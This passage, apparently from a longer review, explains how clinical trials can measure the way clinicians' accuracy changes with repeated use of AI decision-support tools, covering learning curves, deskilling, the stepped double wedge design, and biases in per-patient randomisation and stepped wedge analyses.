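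Item 14b reads in full, "Report on the user learning curves evaluation." It does not specify a measure of performance or a minimum number of cases. Vasey and colleagues explain that researchers who have not evaluated learning curves can satisfy the item by saying so and giving a reason. A study can therefore comply fully and still contain no information about learning. This is partly because DECIDE-AI sets standards for reporting studies, not for conducting them.

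Even so, compliance has been poor. Leonard-Hawkhead and colleagues checked 19 studies of AI for glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and found that the studies reported an average of 30.3% of the AI-specific details. None reported users' training, exposure or learning curves.

This result probably makes early evaluations look worse than they are. Nine of the 19 studies were published before the guideline. Leonard-Hawkhead and colleagues also treated patients' informed consent as a sign that a study was an early clinical evaluation. Some of the studies seem only to have tested an algorithm's accuracy, and they would have had no learning curve to report if no clinician used the AI's output.

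In *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure*, Gupta, Pearce and colleagues (2025) used stricter criteria, including only studies that compared care with and without an AI tool in a real clinical setting. They found six. The median study reported 3.5 of the 17 AI-specific items. Two of the six assessed agreement between users and the AI, and only one described the users. Some of these studies also predated the guideline.

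Most of the six did not report whether clinicians had acted on the AI's advice. In one study where researchers did ask about use, only a quarter of the intensive care physicians said they regularly used the tool, which predicted when patients could come off a ventilator. A weak result there could mean that the predictions were inaccurate, or that they were accurate but few physicians looked at them.

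## A trial design that measures the effect of repeated use

Better reporting would show how much practice clinicians had with a tool, but not how that practice affected them. The ROLARR analysis could not determine the effect of practice on surgeons, because nobody had randomised their experience. Wang and Baiocchi have designed a trial that randomises clinicians' exposure to an AI tool.

Only 51 of the 274 trials in the review looked for effects of repeated use, and few had a design suited to it. Most trials (189) randomised people to work with or without the algorithm, or to do both in a random order. Another 52 randomised individual decisions, so that each person worked with the algorithm on some cases and without it on others. Eleven randomised whole groups of people, and only two of those introduced the algorithm to different groups at different times.

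### Four effects

A clinician's accuracy on, say, her hundredth case may depend on whether she sees the AI's output for that case and on whether she saw its output on earlier cases.

| Cases 1 to 99 | Case 100 | Correct on case 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | Without AI | 80% |
| Without AI | With AI | 88% |
| With AI | With AI | 85% |
| With AI | Without AI | 76% |

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects by comparing these histories:

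- The *global effect*, τ, compares clinicians who have always had AI with clinicians who have never had it. Here it is 85 − 80 = +5 percentage points.
- The *immediate effect*, δ, compares clinicians who see the AI for the first time on this case with clinicians who have never had it: 88 − 80 = +8.
- The *habituation effect*, Δ, compares clinicians who have always had AI with those seeing it for the first time: 85 − 88 = −3.
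- The *skilling effect*, λ, compares clinicians who have just lost the AI with clinicians who have never had it: 76 − 80 = −4.

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, because the first-time users' 88% cancels out: (88 − 80) + (85 − 88) = 85 − 80. Reporting only the +5 would leave out both the deskilling and the drop in benefit since clinicians started using the tool. A negative skilling effect is deskilling in the strict sense, because the comparison is with colleagues who worked unaided throughout. Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian colonoscopy study had such a comparison group.

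All four effects can differ from one case number to the next, so Wang and Baiocchi give each a subscript *t*. Nobody has any habits on her first case with the tool, so Δ₁ is zero, and the change in the global effect since then is:

τ_t − τ₁ = (δ_t − δ₁) + Δ_t

This design separates the effect of practice with the tool from the effects of everything else that changes during a trial. Suppose the global effect grows from 4 points to 10, but clinicians who first see the AI late in the trial already gain 9 points. Then only one of the six extra points comes from practice. The other five must have another cause, such as harder cases, where advice is more useful.

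### When the first reaction and the habit pull apart

The immediate and habituation effects can have opposite signs. The radiologist in the first section got 78% of scans right alone, 70% when she first used a new tool, and eventually 85% with it. If someone new to the tool at that later stage would still start at 70%, the immediate effect is −8 points, the habituation effect +15 and the global effect +7. Wang and Baiocchi call the early phase a "burn-in" period. They suggest having clinicians get through it in realistic training sessions before they use the tool on real patients, or making the tool easier to learn.

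A positive immediate effect with negative habituation means the tool helps at first but helps less later. The global effect may still be positive, as in the table, or the tool may have become harmful. Wang and Baiocchi recommend refresher training, or showing advice only when it is likely to help.

Researchers cannot tell from the two signs whether clinicians have become too deferential or have stopped paying attention, so Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing the clinicians. The trial's data should also help if researchers analyse cases with right and wrong advice separately, as in the model adapted from ROLARR.

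Wang and Baiocchi also show how to estimate the gain in accuracy per changed decision, by dividing the overall gain in accuracy by the rise in the share of decisions that match the AI. In the example from the first section, the clinician was right in 56% of cases without the AI and matched its answer in 60%. On her first assisted case, these figures rose to 62% and 70%, so the gain per changed decision was (62 − 56)/(70 − 60), or 0.6. After she had learned to defer, they were 74% and 90%. She was changing three times as many decisions, but the gain per changed decision was still (74 − 56)/(90 − 60), or 0.6.

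This calculation assumes that advice never pushes a clinician away from the AI's answer. If the same clinician develops better judgement instead, the result is (82 − 56)/(82 − 60), or 1.18, which is impossible because one changed decision cannot produce more than one extra correct answer. The assumption fails because she now rejects some of the AI's wrong answers that she would have given without its advice, so it can fail for the clinicians who use the tool best.

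### The stepped double wedge

An ordinary stepped wedge trial staggers only the starts. Wang and Baiocchi add groups that stop at different times, as well as some clinicians who always have the AI and some who never do. They call this a *stepped double wedge*. With four cases each, the smallest version has eight clinicians:

| Clinician | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, always | AI | AI | AI | AI |
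| B, never | – | – | – | – |
| C, starts at case 2 | – | AI | AI | AI |
| D, starts at case 3 | – | – | AI | AI |
| E, starts at case 4 | – | – | – | AI |
| F, stops at case 2 | AI | – | – | – |
| G, stops at case 3 | AI | AI | – | – |
| H, stops at case 4 | AI | AI | AI | – |

A real trial would put several clinicians in each row. To estimate the effects at case 3, researchers compare average results on that case:

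| Effect at case 3 | Clinicians | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Global | A and H | B and E |
| Immediate | D | B and E |
| Habituation | A and H | D |
| Skilling | G | B and E |

H can join A because she has had the AI on every case so far, and E can join B because she has not had it yet. This works only if clinicians do not change their behaviour in anticipation of gaining or losing the AI. If H knew that she would lose the AI on her next case, she might start practising without it, so researchers should not tell clinicians the schedule.

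All these comparisons are between randomly assigned clinicians who have reached the same case number. If everyone improves with general experience, or later patients are harder, both sides change in the same way.

Wang and Baiocchi also work out how many clinicians to assign to each row. They use a *minimax* design, which minimizes the worst-case combined error of the four estimates. With 100 clinicians and five periods, their formula gives about 15 who never have AI, 12 who always have it, 42 who start at one of four times and 30 who stop at one of four times (these add up to 99 because of rounding). The never-assisted group is the largest single group because the estimates of three of the four effects depend on it. The groups that stop are the smallest because each contributes directly to only one estimate when it stops.

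### Why randomising each patient misleads

Many trials of clinical software randomise patients instead, for example by showing the AI's output only for patients with even record numbers. This is convenient and compares each clinician with herself, so differences in skill between clinicians largely cancel out. But a clinician who sees advice for half of her patients may not develop the same habits as one who sees it for all of them.

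The model of deference from the first section shows how large the error can be. With the numbers used there, seeing advice for the first time raises the clinician's chance of matching the AI by 10 percentage points, and repeated exposure can add as many as 20 more as her score *S* rises. With ρ at 0.98, *S* averages 0.566 over her first 100 cases if she has the AI for all of them. If she has it for a random half, the average is half that, 0.283.

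- With AI for every patient, she matches it more often by 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.566, or 21.3 percentage points.
- With AI for half of her patients, she matches it more often on those patients by 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.283, or 15.7 points.

In this model, each extra match is right 80% of the time and wrong 20% of the time, so it adds 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 correct decisions on average. The AI's true benefit under full use is therefore 12.8 points, but the trial that randomises patients finds only 9.4. Wang and Baiocchi's general formula for the error is:

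bias = −(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β_S × [1 − (1 − ρ^T)/(T(1 − ρ))]

Here *p* is the share of patients for whom the clinician sees the AI, μ is the AI's accuracy, β_S is the largest possible effect of exposure and *T* is the number of cases. The part in square brackets is the average of *S* under full use. With these numbers, the bias is −0.5 × 0.6 × 0.20 × 0.566, or −3.4 points, which matches the difference between 12.8 and 9.4.

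The same calculation applies to better judgement and neglect, with β_S at 0.2 and −0.5 as before. All figures are accuracy gains in percentage points.

| Habit that develops | Trial that randomises patients, 100 cases | Full use, average over 100 cases | Full use, case 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | 9.4 | 12.8 | 16.4 |
| Better judgement | 11.7 | 17.3 | 23.3 |
| Neglect | 4.3 | 2.6 | 0.8 |

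The trial underestimates the benefit when exposure improves results and overestimates it when exposure makes them worse. Running the trial longer doesn't fix this. If clinicians come to neglect the tool, its benefit under full use eventually drops to zero in this model, while the trial's estimate would settle at a gain of 3 points. For neglect, the long-run bias is largest when the AI is right in 75% of cases. The bias is smaller with a more accurate AI because clinicians see fewer of the errors that lead them to neglect it, and smaller with a less accurate one because the AI provides less benefit to begin with.

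The models of deference and neglect make the strong assumption that a clinician is equally likely to match the AI whether it is right or wrong. The clinician in the example is therefore right in only 40% of the cases that the AI gets wrong, which is worse than guessing. Deferring to the AI would improve her accuracy as long as it is right more than half the time.

Deference can do harm when the clinician is better, and randomising patients can hide that harm. At the second hospital in the previous section, a clinician gained 2.5 points while sceptical and lost 5 once she fully deferred. If using the AI for half of her patients moved her halfway to full deference, the trial would find a loss of only 1.25 points.

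Wang and Baiocchi's three models also leave out the skilling effect, which would add a further error. Half exposure might put the clinicians in this section's first table midway between newcomers and habitual users, so they would be right in 86.5% of cases with AI and 78% without it. The trial would then report a benefit of 8.5 points, when full use brings only 5. Budzyń and colleagues raised this problem about colonoscopy trials.

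### A judge who saw every second score

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, had already found this problem in a criminal justice trial. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge deciding whether to release defendants before trial saw a computed risk score only in even-numbered cases. Raji and Liu argue that people try to decide consistently, so a judge might ignore a score she sees in only half of her cases but use it if she saw it in all of them.

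They model a judge's reliance on the score, which they call *responsiveness*, in three ways. It can rise with the share of past cases in which she saw a score, fall when she sees more high-risk predictions than she can act on, or fall as she sees more errors.

Their comparison has two identical judges. In one trial, both see scores in half of their cases. In the other, one judge always sees scores and her colleague never does. Suppose a judge's responsiveness starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.4 times the share of her cases that have a score, and that following every recommendation would raise the detention rate by 30 percentage points. The measured rise would be 0.30 × (0.5 + 0.2), or 21 points, in the first trial and 0.30 × (0.5 + 0.4), or 27 points, in the second.

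If limited capacity drives the change, randomising cases overestimates the effect instead. With the same numbers, and high-risk predictions in half of cases, responsiveness falls by 0.1 when judges see half of the scores and by 0.2 when they see all. Randomising cases then gives an estimate of 12 points, compared with 9 when one judge sees every score.

The original researchers had looked for carry-over between cases and found no significant sign of it. Raji and Liu explain that the test could easily have missed this kind of carry-over, because it compared different orderings of the cases with and without a score, and the judge saw scores about half of the time in every ordering.

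Raji and Liu also used the Wisconsin data to simulate judges whose responsiveness changes. Giving all the scores to one judge instead of splitting them changed the estimated effect on decisions by up to tenfold for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. These results depend on judges behaving as the model assumes. The data can't be used to test that assumption because they cover only one real judge, who saw half of the scores throughout.

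Both papers' models make habits depend on the *share* of recent cases with advice. This is plausible for attention, since a radiologist who regularly has to read alone may stay in the habit of searching the whole film. It is less plausible for knowledge. Once she has learned that the AI mistakes nipple shadows for tumours, she probably won't forget it because half of her films come without AI. If the *number* of assisted cases matters instead, having AI for only half of her films just makes her learn more slowly, and the resulting bias would fade in a long trial. Researchers could test this by giving some clinicians AI for every patient and others AI for half, then comparing the groups after equal numbers of assisted cases.

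### The price of the double wedge

The double wedge avoids the bias but needs many more clinicians, because it compares different people, whose skills vary, and each estimate uses only some of them. Wang and Baiocchi simulated both designs and compared their typical error, from bias and chance together, in estimating the average global effect. The table shows roughly how many clinicians a trial needs before the double wedge becomes more accurate.

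| Strength of the exposure effect (β_S, ignoring its sign) | Deference | Better judgement | Neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,678 | 1,247 | More than they tested |
| 0.1 | 833 | 260 | More than they tested |
| 0.2 | 175 | Better at every size they tested | 5,827 |

The median trial in the review had 89 participants, and the median trial that randomised decisions had 27 or 28. For a trial of that size, randomising patients will often give the smaller error, even though its estimate is biased. The double wedge is weakest for neglect, because *S* then rises only after the AI makes a mistake. The design therefore removes little bias but still adds uncertainty.

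If a trial only has to estimate the global effect, it is simpler to randomise each clinician to have the AI always or never. This also avoids the bias from partial exposure, and every clinician contributes to the estimate throughout. By comparison, in the five-period double wedge with 100 clinicians, only about 27 contribute to that estimate in the last period. But the simpler design cannot separate a first reaction from a habit, or detect deskilling.

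The number of groups also grows with the number of switching times. If clinicians could switch at any of 100 cases, the trial would need at least 200 clinicians, and more with the minimax proportions. Trialists could reduce this number by letting clinicians switch only every 50 cases, but the "immediate" effect would then include some habituation. In the model of deference, an average over the first 50 assisted cases includes 36% of the eventual shift.

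A compromise is to switch clinicians only once. Clinicians could work with or without AI for several months, then some in each group would switch and the rest would carry on. For 100 clinicians, Wang and Baiocchi's formula gives about 31 who never have AI, 25 who always have it, 25 who start at the switch and 18 who stop. If researchers concentrate on the first few cases after the switch, they can estimate all four effects, though only at one level of exposure.

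The design also assumes that clinicians do not influence one another. A doctor who hears colleagues complain about false alarms may distrust a tool before she has used it. Doctors also share resources, so an AI's warnings can lead some to fill intensive care beds that others need. In either case, researchers may have to randomise whole clinics, which makes it much less practical to have many groups. Penda's 16 clinics in Kenya would be enough for four groups of four.

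However, Penda's software would not fit the design, because Wang and Baiocchi assume that the algorithm stays fixed and recommends one of a few possible decisions. A language model writes free text that depends on what the user types, and it may adapt to that user over time. Penda also changed its prompts repeatedly during the rollout. Even with a fixed algorithm, the design measures effects only for as long as the trial lasts. Estimating what happens after years of use would require strong assumptions or a great deal of data.

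### How a stepped wedge trial can get the sign wrong

Hospitals often introduce software one site at a time, which suits an ordinary stepped wedge trial. The usual analysis assumes that the treatment reaches its full effect at once and then stays constant:

result = usual level of the clinic + effect of the month + θ × (1 if the clinic has AI, 0 if not) + chance

If clinicians' habits change with exposure, there is no single θ to estimate. Avi Kenny and colleagues show in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* that this analysis instead estimates a weighted sum of the effects at each length of exposure, and that some of the weights can be negative.

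In this example, four groups of clinics start using AI one month apart during a five-month trial, and the correlation between a clinic's average results in any two months is 0.5. Kenny and colleagues' formula gives the weights. The last two columns apply these weights to the effects of two invented tools, measured in percentage points of accuracy.

| Month of AI use | Weight | Tool with a growing benefit | Tool with a fading benefit |
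|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0 | 8 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0 | 6 |
| Third | −0.05 | 6 | 2 |
| Fourth | −0.15 | 8 | 0 |
| True average | | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Expected estimate from the usual analysis | | −1.5 | 8.9 |

The analysis makes the first tool look harmful, although the tool never harms anyone. For the second tool, the analysis estimates a larger benefit than patients received in any month.

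The negative weights arise because the analysis uses clinics that already have AI to help estimate what would have happened in the others without it. It assumes that the effect of AI in these clinics has stopped changing. When they continue to improve with practice, the analysis treats the improvement as a general trend and subtracts it from the results of clinics that have just started. By the fifth month every clinic has AI, so there are no clinics left in which to measure the trend without it.

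A correlation of 0.5 is not extreme. It would be 0.72 if only 5% of the variation between patients came from differences between clinics and each clinic contributed 50 patients a month. With no correlation, the four weights would be 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, so none would be negative, but the estimate would still mostly reflect the first month. *Surrogate-Assisted Estimation of Exposure-Time Effects in Stepped-Wedge Trials with Administratively Censored Outcomes* (2026) also warns that trials with different rollout schedules may estimate different quantities. Two trials of the same AI could therefore disagree just because one hospital group introduced it faster.

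Kenny and colleagues recommend estimating a separate effect for each length of exposure and then averaging them. They applied this method to a trial that withdrew weekend services, such as physiotherapy, from 12 Australian hospital wards. The usual analysis suggested that patients stayed about 12% longer without these services, and the exposure-time analysis suggested 26%. They also reanalysed a Washington State trial of treatment for the partners of people with sexually transmitted infections. The odds ratio for infection was 0.95 in the usual analysis and 1.17 in the exposure-time analysis. Both confidence intervals included 1, so neither analysis established an effect, but the first estimate suggested lower odds of infection and the second suggested higher odds.

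Counting time from each clinic's start is right for habits, which develop with use, but wrong for a software update that reaches every clinic on the same day. Lee, Turner and Kenny (2024), in *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary*, simulated both situations. When the effect grew with exposure, from 0 to 6 with an average of 2.83, the usual analysis gave a negative estimate on average. When the effect faded over calendar time, from 6 to 0, the usual analysis came fairly close, but the exposure-time analysis gave a negative estimate on average, although the true effect was never below zero. Lee and colleagues did not study the two kinds of change together, as they would occur in a trial where clinicians gain experience while developers release updates.

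The exposure-time analysis also needs more patients. *Adequacy radii for stepped-wedge trials with time-varying effects* (Halkiewicz and Alexeev, 2026) cites an estimate that keeping the same power commonly takes 1.5 to 3 times the sample size. Long exposure is the hardest to study because only the clinics that start first reach it. *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials when the treatment effect varies* (2025) describes a six-step design that needed about 200 people per clinic in each period to estimate the average effect over all six periods of exposure, and about 400 to estimate it over the last three.

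Halkiewicz and Alexeev show that trialists take a risk if they try to avoid this drawback by first testing whether the effect changes and using the simpler analysis if it seems constant. With one common version of the usual analysis, a typical variation of only 12% of the planned effect can reduce the coverage of a 95% confidence interval to 90%. For a planned benefit of 10 points, that is a typical deviation of 1.2 points from the average effect. They also examined a trial of digital support for tuberculosis patients at 18 health facilities, in which the effect showed no detectable change with exposure. However, the test would have had only a 37% chance of detecting a change large enough to halve the interval's coverage.

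They recommend leaving some sites without the treatment until the trial ends, as the double wedge does with its never-assisted clinicians. In a five-period trial with 24 sites, the exposure-time estimate has 2.27 times the variance of the usual estimate if every site eventually starts the treatment. Leaving four sites without it until the end reduces this to 1.52 times. A hospital group could therefore get a more precise estimate of how clinicians' habits develop by delaying the AI at a sixth of its sites for a few months.
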